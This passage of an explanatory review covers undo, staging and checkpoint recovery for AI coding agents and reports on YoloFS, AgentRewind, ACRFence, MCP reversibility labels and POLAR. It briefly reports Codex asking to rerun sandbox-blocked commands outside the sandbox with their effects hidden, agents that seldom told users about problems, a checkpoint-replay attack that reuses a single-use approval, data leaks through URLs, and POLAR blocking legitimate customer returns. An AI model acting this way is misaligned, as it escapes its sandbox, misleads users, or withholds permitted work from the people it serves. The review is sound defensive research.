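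They then measured convenience with 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. The table shows both tests. A question here means any point where the user had to act before the agent could continue.

| Product | Damage reached real files | Agent asked before running the command | Routine tasks completed | Questions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
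| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 10 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 10 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini failed to run the command in the other two tasks. Codex looks as safe as YoloFS in the second column only because the researchers stopped the count when it asked for permission. Codex ran each command in a sandbox and, when the sandbox blocked one, asked to run it again outside. The permission request showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user who expected a routine operation would have had no reason to refuse.

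With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks. In one of these, a command that should only have checked the code deleted two files. The agent remarked that this was unusual for such a tool and undid the deletion. In the other three tasks it accepted the damage, which stayed staged for the user to reject. Without YoloFS, the same model had let the damage through in ten of the 11 tasks. The difference was that YoloFS gave it a list of changed files and a way to restore them.

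In all three cases the list of changes showed the damage, but the agent mistook it for the intended result. In the first, a release script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion for a normal part of a release. In the second, an installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults, which the agent judged to be safe and expected. In the third, a program meant to repair settings files overwrote them, and the agent assumed that these were the repairs. In Norman's terms these were mistakes, and feedback that shows only what happened rarely corrects a mistake. The user may recognize the damage, because she knows whether she still wanted the original folder.

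The test cannot show whether she would notice, because it had no human participants and a program answered the prompts. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines, which made it easier for the agent to spot anything odd. In a large project a single command may change hundreds of files, and two missing ones would be harder to notice. With only 11 tasks, the 73% success rate is uncertain, and a similar set could plausibly give anything from about 43% to 90%.

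The routine tasks help address another worry, that an agent with an easy undo might reverse changes the user wanted. The agent completed 99% of these tasks, even though some asked for a deletion. YoloFS reduced questions mainly inside the project folder, where the user had to answer none, compared with 0.8 per task for Claude Code alone. Over all 112 tasks, the user had to answer about 45 questions instead of about 100. Codex asked equally few, so the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is in what happens after a harmful command.

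### The review at the end

YoloFS moves most of the user's work to a single review when the session ends. By the earlier arithmetic, a person who reads prompts to catch one harmful command in 1,000, each of which would lose her an hour, should spend less than three seconds on each prompt. With the same figures, the chance that a session of 50 commands includes at least one harmful command is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. If the review catches 80% of harmful sessions, she should spend up to 0.049 × 0.8 × 3,600 seconds, or about 140 seconds, on it.

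That is still under three seconds for each command. The review is the better choice only if the list of final changes takes less time to read than the 50 commands would. It usually should, because the list leaves out anything the agent created and later removed, and it names the changed files, whereas a command may name only a script. But a user who has accepted 100 harmless reviews may accept the next one by reflex, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens the skills people need to check them.

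A long session also gives her time to change the same files herself. If she edits the real "app.js" while the agent's version is staged, committing will replace it with the agent's version and apparently erase her edits, unless she notices the difference in the review. Shared editors have rules for such conflicts, but Zhong and colleagues leave them to other systems.

### What staging cannot hold back

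In 17% of the reports of harm, the agent had leaked a secret, such as a password or an access key. Staging can't prevent this because reading a file leaves no change for the user to discard. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before the agent reads certain files. By default it asks about files in the user's home folder, where people tend to keep their keys. If an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, and the package tries to read a key, YoloFS pauses the read and shows the user the file's name and the operation the program is attempting. If she refuses, the agent learns which access was denied and can look for another package.

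She can also attach a rule to the file or folder so that she isn't asked again. If she does not answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access, whereas Teitelman's DWIM went ahead when the programmer did not answer. Each default suits its purpose, because a programmer could undo a spelling correction but no one can undo the leak of a key to an attacker.

Commands also affect things other than files. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, points out that each attempt at a repair may restart programs, install packages, alter a local database or change what is open in a browser. Restoring only the files could leave a running program with settings that no longer match them. A database program that was running before the session may also write to the real files, outside YoloFS, when the agent sends it a command. StateFork provides a common way to save and restore the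 whole environment, including its databases and the memory of running programs.

Neither system could have restored PocketOS's database, because the deletion took place on Railway's computers. YoloFS might have asked Crane for permission before the agent read the access key, if the key was in a folder that YoloFS guards. Once the agent had sent the command, only Railway could have made the deletion reversible, as it later did for similar deletions by adding the 48-hour delay.

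## Returning an agent to a checkpoint

YoloFS can restore an agent's files, and Railway's 48-hour delay can save a database, but an agent also has a context, the text that the model reads before each step. It contains the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands. A program can cut this text off at any earlier point, and the model will continue as if nothing later had happened. Returning an agent to a checkpoint (here a saved state, not a pause for confirmation) can therefore mean restoring its context, the things it has changed, or both.

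### Context and world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state, which is its context and the beliefs it contains, from the world state, which is the changes the agent has made to its surroundings. A program can always restore the epistemic state by shortening the context. Whether it can restore the world state depends on what the agent did, so the paper sorts actions into four classes.

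| Class | What it takes to restore the world | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action left the world unchanged | Reading a file, searching a database |
| Reversible | The opposite action | Creating a file, switching a setting on |
| Compensable | A new action that makes the result acceptable, at some cost | Sending an e-mail, booking a ticket |
| Irreversible | No action will do, or the cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

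Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has sent the wrong e-mail, a better model cannot avoid the work of compensating for it. This follows from their definitions, and it means that developers can reduce that work only by changing the agent's tools or by postponing steps that are hard to reverse.

### One price list restored in four ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to raise every price in "prices.csv" by 10%. The file lists a lamp at $20, along with its product code. The agent reads the file and runs a script, which raises the lamp's price to $22 but deletes the column of product codes. There is a checkpoint from just before the script ran.

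| What goes back | The file | What the agent's context contains | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Lamp at $22, no codes | The script ran and lost the codes | Tries to rebuild the codes |
| Context only | Lamp at $22, no codes | The lamp costs $20 and work has not begun | Runs a script again, which raises the lamp to $24.20 |
| Files only | Lamp at $20, with codes | The script ran and lost the codes | Puts back codes that are already there and leaves the lamp at $20 |
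| Both | Lamp at $20, with codes | The lamp costs $20 and work has not begun | Writes a similar script, which may lose the codes again |

After a context-only restoration, the agent repeats its action because its context contains no trace of the first attempt. Reading the file again could reveal the problem, but the agent has no obvious reason to do so, since the old contents are already in its context. Repeating a command that sets the lamp's price to $22 does no harm, but repeating one that raises the price by 10% makes it too high.

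Restoring only the files leaves the agent with false beliefs about the file. Restoring its context as well makes its beliefs true again, but also removes the one useful thing the agent learned, which is that its script deletes codes.

When a person presses undo in Word, the document goes back but her memory does not, as in a files-only restoration. She isn't misled, because she remembers pressing undo and usually why. She would be in the agent's position only if a colleague undid her work overnight without telling her. The people who improved their road maps by reversing decisions also remembered the routes they had abandoned. An agent remembers a reversal and the work it abandoned only if something adds that information to the restored context.

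### AgentRewind and the note to the restored agent

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It finds more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context and project folder each time the model makes a decision, and restores the two together. An agent that judges itself stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints and choose one, but it must write a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. AgentRewind then restores the files, loads the old context and adds the notes from all attempts so far. It reads the results of earlier commands from a log instead of running them again, so the steps before the checkpoint do not take effect twice.

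Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task had between 5 and 12 requirements. When an agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement it had failed, and the run ended if it failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed with two models from OpenAI.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
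|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the present state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again from the beginning, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, while a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Another experiment, run with GPT-5.4, switched off parts of AgentRewind one at a time. Four rows of the results correspond to the four ways of restoring the price list, and a fifth row covers a full restoration without the note.

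| What went back | Note about the failed attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 62.2% |
| Context only | Yes | 43.9% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% |
| Both | Yes | 87.8% |
| Both | No | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was much worse than carrying on, even though the agent had a note about its failure. Restoring only the files helped very little. Surprisingly, restoring both context and files without a note was 11 points worse than never going back, probably because the old context no longer contained the message about the failed requirement, so the agent made the same choices again. The researchers had also set the model to pick its most likely output at each step, which makes repetition more likely.

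These tasks may favor AgentRewind. Its developers built the benchmark, and many of the tasks involve operations that the ordinary tools cannot undo, such as rewriting a project's history, although every task can be solved without going back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, against 78.7% for carrying on and 70.8% for starting again. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time or computation, so the higher scores don't show that rewinding is efficient.

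AgentRewind also depends on an outside check to detect when the agent's work has failed. Few users have one for everyday tasks. Without one, an agent that mistakes damage for the intended result would see no reason to go back. Claude Code made this mistake in three of the 11 YoloFS tests.

### What the note should contain

A note can mislead the agent. In the price list example, "the script deletes the product codes" is still true after a full restoration, but "the lamp costs $22" is not. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that separates these two kinds of statement. It holds the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the agent takes from the restored checkpoint. The agent should treat anything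 it observed as a result of an undone action as history and check it again.

The agent can request a return to a checkpoint, but a separate reviewer call to the same model decides whether it should go back. This call also checks the run every four to eight steps, in case the agent has not detected that it is stuck.

Yu and colleagues tested the system with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools such as web search. They compared it with five other methods, including some that give the agent feedback and some that restore earlier states. Their system had the highest average success rate with every model, by 3.0 to 6.6 points, and the highest rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

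On the science experiments, the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without any recovery method. Going back without the memory raised this to 69.4%, and keeping the memory without going back raised it to 70.5%. Doing both raised it to 76.8%, a larger gain than the other two combined. Going back without a memory helped slightly here but did harm in the AgentRewind test. Part of the difference may come from the rule that ended a run after five identical failures, which penalized agents that repeated themselves.

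*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes another system that restores earlier states and passes on lessons from abandoned attempts.

### How far to go back

Returning to too early a checkpoint discards good work, as undoing too many steps does in a word processor. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue some files, including six damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid images.

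The agent that carried on made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. The agent that started again recovered the originals but lost its library repairs each time, and had not finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the cataloguing program. It kept its repairs, corrected the setting and met all ten requirements.

Yu and colleagues' rule is to choose the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is absent. Zhai and colleagues propose a similar rule for when users change their instructions partway through a task. The agent should return to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In one test, a user asked for an indoor dinner, then changed the request to an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight steps of its work, compensated for one and replanned the rest.

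They tested the rule on simulated planning tasks, in which another model scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that followed the rule averaged 3.07, and agents that started again averaged 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that followed the rule discarded 0.78 completed steps per task, compared with 11.41 for those that started again. However, they used more tokens, the units in which models process text (about 137,000 against 117,000), so the rule saved finished work but not computation. Agents that received the new instructions and carried on scored 2.78, so going back improved the results only modestly.

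### Payments made twice

Besides the agent's context, AgentRewind restores only the project folder. If the agent has paid a bill since the checkpoint, the payment stands but the restored context contains no record of it, so the agent may pay again. Restoring the files along with the context doesn't prevent this, because the bank's records don't change.

Payment services usually guard against accidental repeats by asking for a unique reference with each request. If a program loses its connection and sends the same request again, the bank recognises the reference and ignores the repeat. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how restoring an agent defeats this protection:

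1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference and sends the money.
2. The agent contacts a service that confirms receipts. Bob controls this service, and its faulty reply crashes the agent.
3. The software running the agent restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment.
4. The agent makes up a new reference and sends the money again. The bank treats this as a separate payment, so Bob has $1,000.

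Zheng and colleagues tested restoring an agent to a checkpoint, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten without. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test shows that restoring an agent can cause duplicates but not how often it does in practice. They also reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once. Users of one framework, CrewAI, had reported duplicate e-mails.

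Restoring an agent can also revive a permission that it has already used. Suppose a manager gives a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee returns the agent to the moment when it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both trials in which the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but it failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

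Both problems can be solved by keeping a record that the restoration doesn't change. In Brown and Patterson's mail system, a proxy kept permanent message identifiers outside the server that the operator rewound. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar log of irreversible actions. After a restoration, a model would compare each new request with the log. If a payment request had the same amount and recipient as a logged one, the agent would receive the earlier reply and no money would move. If they were different, the system would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work.

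They had not yet built this system, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could be wrong or deceived. It might also need help recognizing legitimate repeats, such as two separate payments of $500 to Bob. A simpler precaution would be to create the reference before the checkpoint. The restored agent would then probably reuse it, and the bank would reject the duplicate. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal rules for saving and resuming agents, measures how well five frameworks follow them and provides a fix.

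### What Claude Code's checkpoints leave out

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message from the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can restore the code and the conversation, only the conversation, or only the code. The last two are the context-only and files-only restorations of the price list example. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the rewind command restores files but leaves the conversation intact, according to *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. A developer who uses it should therefore tell the agent that the files have been restored.

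The documentation lists several things that a rewind in Claude Code does not restore:

- Files that the agent changed with shell commands, such as deleting or moving them.
- Most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that carry out parts of a task.
- Edits that the user makes by hand or in another session, unless they affect files that the current session has also edited.
- Files that a project reaches through certain kinds of link. Claude Code skips them and warns the user how many it has skipped.

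Claude Code keeps file snapshots only for the 100 most recent checkpoints, and by default deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control for permanent history.

The first gap is the most serious, since shell commands caused most of the damage in the public reports. It is also harder to avoid than the outline-mode gap in Word 5.1. A Word user chose when to switch modes and could learn not to switch before risky edits. In Claude Code, the agent usually decides whether to change a file with its editing tool or a shell command, so the user can't tell which changes she will be able to undo unless she watches how the agent makes them.

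Word 5.1 greyed out the undo command when it was unavailable. Similarly, Claude Code hides the options to restore code when it has recorded no file edits since the chosen point, but it still offers to restore the conversation. If the agent raised the prices with a shell command, a user who accepts this offer restores only the context, and the agent may raise the prices again.

Mixing recorded and unrecorded changes causes a different problem. Suppose the agent uses its editing tool to make a program read "prices-2026.csv" instead of "prices.csv", then renames the file to match with a shell command. Restoring the code brings back the old program, which looks for "prices.csv", but the file still has its new name. The project is now in a state it was never in before, much like the circle in Prakash and Knister's drawing program that ended up with a radius of 2.

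### Whether easy rewinding reduces planning

In the puzzle experiments, people planned less when they could undo a move quickly. An agent might also plan less if it could return to a checkpoint with almost no effort, but there is little evidence for this.

In the closest test, from *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), models solved spatial puzzles one step at a time, with and without the option to take back moves. With that option, GPT-OSS finished more puzzles but solved fewer correctly, and its accuracy fell by 5.8%. On average, one action in three was a step back. The weaker models went back most often, while the stronger ones rarely did, even though they might have gained most from correcting a few errors. This could mean that going back replaces planning, or only that weaker models reach more dead ends.

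In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), users asked agents to act on a record and said that nothing else depended on it, a claim the agents could check. The agents acted more often when the action could be undone, and they seldom told the user about the problem. This is closer to the carelessness that Dix and colleagues feared from undo, although an agent that takes more chances with reversible actions may be behaving sensibly.

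Neither experiment measured how far ahead the agents planned. A direct test, following O'Hara and Payne, would give agents the same task with an easy rewind and with a difficult one, and compare how much they reasoned before each action.

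## Labelling agent tools by whether their effects can be undone

Zhai and colleagues sorted actions by what it takes to restore the world afterwards. Their classes help only if an agent, or the program that supervises it, knows an action's class before the action runs. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to supply this information by labelling 536 tools with five classes. They also wrote a program that looks up the class of each proposed call, and tested whether some of the promised recoveries work. The paper is a preprint, and Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, built the labels and program they evaluate.

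The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server here is a program that offers tools, such as those for reading and changing a database.

### Five classes and three requirements

| Class | What it takes to reverse the action | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
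| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Making a commit, which saves a version of a project in Git | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can later delete | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort | Emptying Git's index, the set of changes selected for the next commit | Ask every time |
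| R4, irreversible | No action will do | Changing rows in a database when nobody has saved the old values | Never act on its own |

Zhai and colleagues put actions that are prohibitively expensive to reverse in the same class as those that are impossible to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi put most of the prohibitively expensive ones in a separate class, R3. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, has only three classes: reversible, compensatable and irreversible.

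Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible. If a tool has several effects, the worst one sets its class, and a tool missing from the registry counts as R4. Some rules lower the class for particular uses of a tool, such as previewing a file edit without making it. A database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, doesn't automatically count as harmless, because it may call a function that changes something.

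An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if three things are true:

1. A complete record of that state exists.
2. The agent already has the authority to write it back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

For example, an agent at a hotel cancels the wrong booking. The hotel's log contains every detail of the booking, which meets the first requirement. But the agent's account may let it cancel bookings but not create them. Even if it can create them, the guest may have received a cancellation notice and booked a room elsewhere. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this "phantom compensation". In their example, an agent successfully withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, but the withdrawal doesn't undo the supplier's action.

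A system can sometimes move an action into R1 by saving the earlier state first. For example, saving a private file before editing it can move the edit into R1, but if the save fails, the edit keeps its original class. Saving the file can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. The staged changes in YoloFS appear to meet all three requirements until the user commits them, as long as nothing leaves the computer in the meantime.

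The classes also assume that a call succeeds as requested. If the connection drops, an agent may not know whether its payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent that refunds the payment without checking may return money it never took. Labelling the payment "compensable" wouldn't prevent this, because the agent also needs to know whether the payment went through.

### Disagreement over the labels

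To check the draft labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, including every tool in R1 and R2. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67, and were lower for six.

| Draft label | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The overall match rate of 51% understates agreement across the registry because the sample included few of the many R0 and R4 tools. If each class's match rate in the table held across the registry, about 74% of the 536 labels would match. Disagreement is concentrated in the classes between R0 and R4, where only 17 of 80 ratings agreed.

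R1 matters most because it is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to a class that requires approval. If he was right, almost no tool in the registry is restorable by default.

This check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Some of the proposed ratings were wrong. For example, the AI put a browser search tool in R0, although the tool could also write its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi planned to measure agreement among three people but did not.

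Some of the disagreement came from the definitions. Changing a shared calendar entry may send its guests a notice. The registry's label depends only on whether the agent can restore the entry, not on such incidental notices, but a reviewer who counts them could reasonably choose R4. Reviewers may also disagree about who can carry out the recovery.

In *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models decided which MCP tools were destructive. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, such as renaming a project, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless. Model-drafted labels may therefore err towards caution, and some of the AI's higher ratings in Sufi's review may have been too high.

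### The hints that tools already carry

MCP lets a server's developer attach four hints to each tool. The hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The protocol's maintainers discuss how the hints are used in a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026). If a developer leaves the hints out, an application should assume the worst. But a dishonest server could describe a tool that deletes files as read-only, so applications must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust.

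None of the four hints indicates whether a tool's effects are reversible. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports a proposal for a "reversibleHint". Waghmare and Sufi derived a class from the existing hints. Read-only tools are R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems are R4. Of the rest, destructive tools are R3 and non-destructive ones are R1. No combination of hints leads to R2, because none of them can indicate compensation.

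The classes derived from the hints differed from the registry's own labels for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, or 25%. The rate is this low because most of the tools only read. Among the 178 tools that the registry labels R1 or above, the hints led to the same class for 83, or 47%. Relying on the hints would have let an agent use 20 tools without approval when the labels required it, and would have required approval for 41 tools when the labels did not. The labels are themselves drafts, so this comparison can't establish which method is right.

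Many tools carry no useful hints. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 26% had no hints. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. The destructive hint has no meaning for a tool marked as read-only, and only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied.

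Applications make little use of the hints they get. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the application either asked the user for approval anyway or never asked. They also calculated what would happen if every application asked about each tool not marked as safe. Destructive tools could then run without approval in 5.4% of their pairings with applications, down from 60.7%. But applications would also ask in 82.6% of their pairings with tools that only looked destructive, up from 32.5%.

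### Restoring a file that a colleague has changed

Waghmare and Sufi tested a few of the recoveries on small files, databases and web pages they had made for the purpose. In the file test, the system saves a copy of a file, an agent edits the file, and a colleague may then make a later change. In an invented example, a file contains two paragraphs, "Meeting on Monday" and "Room 4". The agent wrongly changes Monday to Tuesday, and a colleague then changes the room to 7.

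| How the system undoes the agent's edit | Resulting file | Colleague's change |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the saved copy | Monday, Room 4 | Lost |
| Restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since | Tuesday, Room 7 | Kept, but the error remains |
| Merges the saved, edited and current versions | Monday, Room 7 | Kept |

Restoring the saved copy returns the file exactly to its earlier state but sends people to the wrong room. A test that checked only whether the original text came back would count this as a success. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue for checking both that the error is gone and that later work survives. The same problem arises in shared editors when one person undoes a change that another has built on.

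These results held for all four versions of the file, which differed only in characters and line endings. When both changes were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Waghmare and Sufi made the changes one at a time, so they did not test what happens if a colleague saves the file between the system's check and its restoration.

### A commit during a merge

The registry puts a Git commit in R1, and the documented way to undo one is a "soft reset". This moves the project's history back by one commit without touching the files or the index. It worked for ordinary commits but failed during a merge, in which a programmer combines two lines of work:

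1. The programmer starts to merge a colleague's work into her own. Until she finishes, Git keeps markers that record the unfinished merge and the version it is bringing in.
2. The agent makes a commit. Git records that the two lines have joined and removes the markers.
3. The agent undoes the commit with a soft reset. The history, files and index return to what they were, but the markers do not.

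The files look right, so the programmer has little reason to suspect a problem. If she commits them, Git will record an ordinary change instead of a merge, and she may have to reconcile the same changes again in a later merge with the same colleague. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the R1 label holds only under certain conditions, though some other recovery procedure might restore the markers.

The soft reset also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, just as global undo in a shared editor can reverse the wrong person's change. The colleague's file stayed on disk. Refusing the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the error.

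### Databases and unsaved drafts

In SQLite, a small database system, the agent could undo creating a table by deleting it. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained, which supports the label R2 rather than R1. If someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row too, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

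Changes to existing rows, which the registry labels R4, were easier to reverse than that label implies. The database had already made each change permanent, so its rollback command did nothing. But when the test program had saved the old value, it could write that value back only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the row and preserved a colleague's changes to other rows. When a colleague had since changed the same row, the condition failed and the colleague's value stayed in place.

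In the browser tests, the agent closed a tab containing text that someone had typed into a web page but not yet submitted. The registry labels closing a tab R3. The table shows what came back when the tab was reopened.

| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | All of it | All of it | Nothing |
| Text box that the page saved after every change | All of it | All of it | All of it |
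| Editor with formatting, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The same action was harmless or destructive depending on the page and the browser, so an agent that knows only the tool's name can't tell which it will be. Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari on a desktop and the other browsers without a visible window, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone.

All the recovery tests used cases chosen to probe particular claims, so they show that a recovery can fail, but not how often. In a further 738 checks, the program always assigned the class its rules called for, but Waghmare and Sufi had derived the expected answers from the same rules.

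### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

If labels let agents carry out restorable actions without asking, people should see fewer permission prompts. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi counted the tool calls in 2,158 recorded agent runs at which their program would have paused for approval. The recordings came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material that agents read, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

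The version of the program they tested also tracks each session, so that once an agent has read any data, a call that could send data to an outsider counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared this version with a rule of asking about every action that changes something and a rule of asking only about severe actions.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
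|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Labels with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 |

The labels did not reduce approval requests on harmless work. Like the simpler rule, they would have interrupted the user about 1.6 times per run. This is probably because few actions fall into R1. Even in the draft registry, only 31 of the 203 tools that change anything could run without approval. Saving files in advance removed only one request from the harmless runs.

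The labels covered all 29 harmful actions, but 11 of these were covered only because Waghmare and Sufi treated reading a web page as a possible leak. An agent can pass private data to an attacker in the address of a page it requests. When they treated web pages as ordinary reading, the labels covered 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The 29 actions come from a set of 47 successful attacks, and the researchers left out the other 18 attacks because they could not tie them to a particular action.

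This protection added only nine requests across 1,209 runs, but someone whose agent mostly works in the messaging service Slack would notice the difference. In 21 harmless runs that used Slack, requests rose 38%, from 34 to 47. Runs involving e-mail and calendars needed four fewer, and the number did not change in the rest.

A replay can't show how people would have answered the approval prompts, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. If people approve most prompts without reading them, stopping an action for approval would prevent far fewer attacks than the table suggests. All the recordings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the researchers had to assign classes to the benchmarks' own tools because the registry doesn't include them.

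Labels might still help people answer the prompts they do see, but the MCP maintainers reported in March that no application displayed hints in its approval prompts. *Task-State Governance* proposes a similar dialog for undo that previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't reverse.

### POLAR's search for a reversing sequence

A label fixed in advance can't take account of the state of a particular booking or file. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, each time an agent proposes a change, searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. The search uses the current state of the database and a catalogue, written by hand for each field of work, that lists how one tool can reverse another.

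Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, which depends on the kind of reversal:

| Kind of reversal | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | *w* | A pair of tools that switch a setting on and off |
| The same tool reverses it, if a condition holds | *w*, or 0 if the condition fails | Changing the baggage on a booking |
| Another action compensates at a cost | *w* × (1 − *l*) | Booking again after a cancellation |
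| The action uses something up | 0 | Spending a single-use voucher |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | E-mailing a voucher to a customer |

Here *w* is the catalogue author's confidence in the entry, and *l* is the share of value lost, such as a fee. If *w* is 0.95 and *l* is 0.1, the step scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. Adding a baggage change that scores 0.99 would leave the sequence at 0.855, but adding an e-mail to the customer would lower it to 0. POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence.

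Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Scores on the shop tasks mostly fell, with GPT-OSS-120B dropping from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of this model's attempts to return goods and 103 to exchange them, because it counted both as outside effects. Customers may have wanted many of these returns and exchanges. Whether an action is reversible is separate from whether the user has authorised it, and automatic reviewers of coding agents have to consider both.

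The gains may come from blocking a weak agent's changes, many of which are wrong, rather than from the search. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues allowed POLAR to use only exact inverses. The airline catalogue contains none, so the system refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system.

The choice of a 0.80 cutoff also strongly affects how often airline actions pass. In a set of logged decisions, at least one proposed airline action passed in 36.6% of cases at 0.80, 17.6% at 0.85 and 100% at 0.50. POLAR never tests the reversing sequence by running it, so if the catalogue omits something, such as the merge markers in Git, POLAR could approve an action that the agent can't fully reverse.

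POLAR can also ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it, which might suit the shop's returns better. Kang and colleagues withheld this version's results because their archived records conflicted with the figures they had originally submitted.
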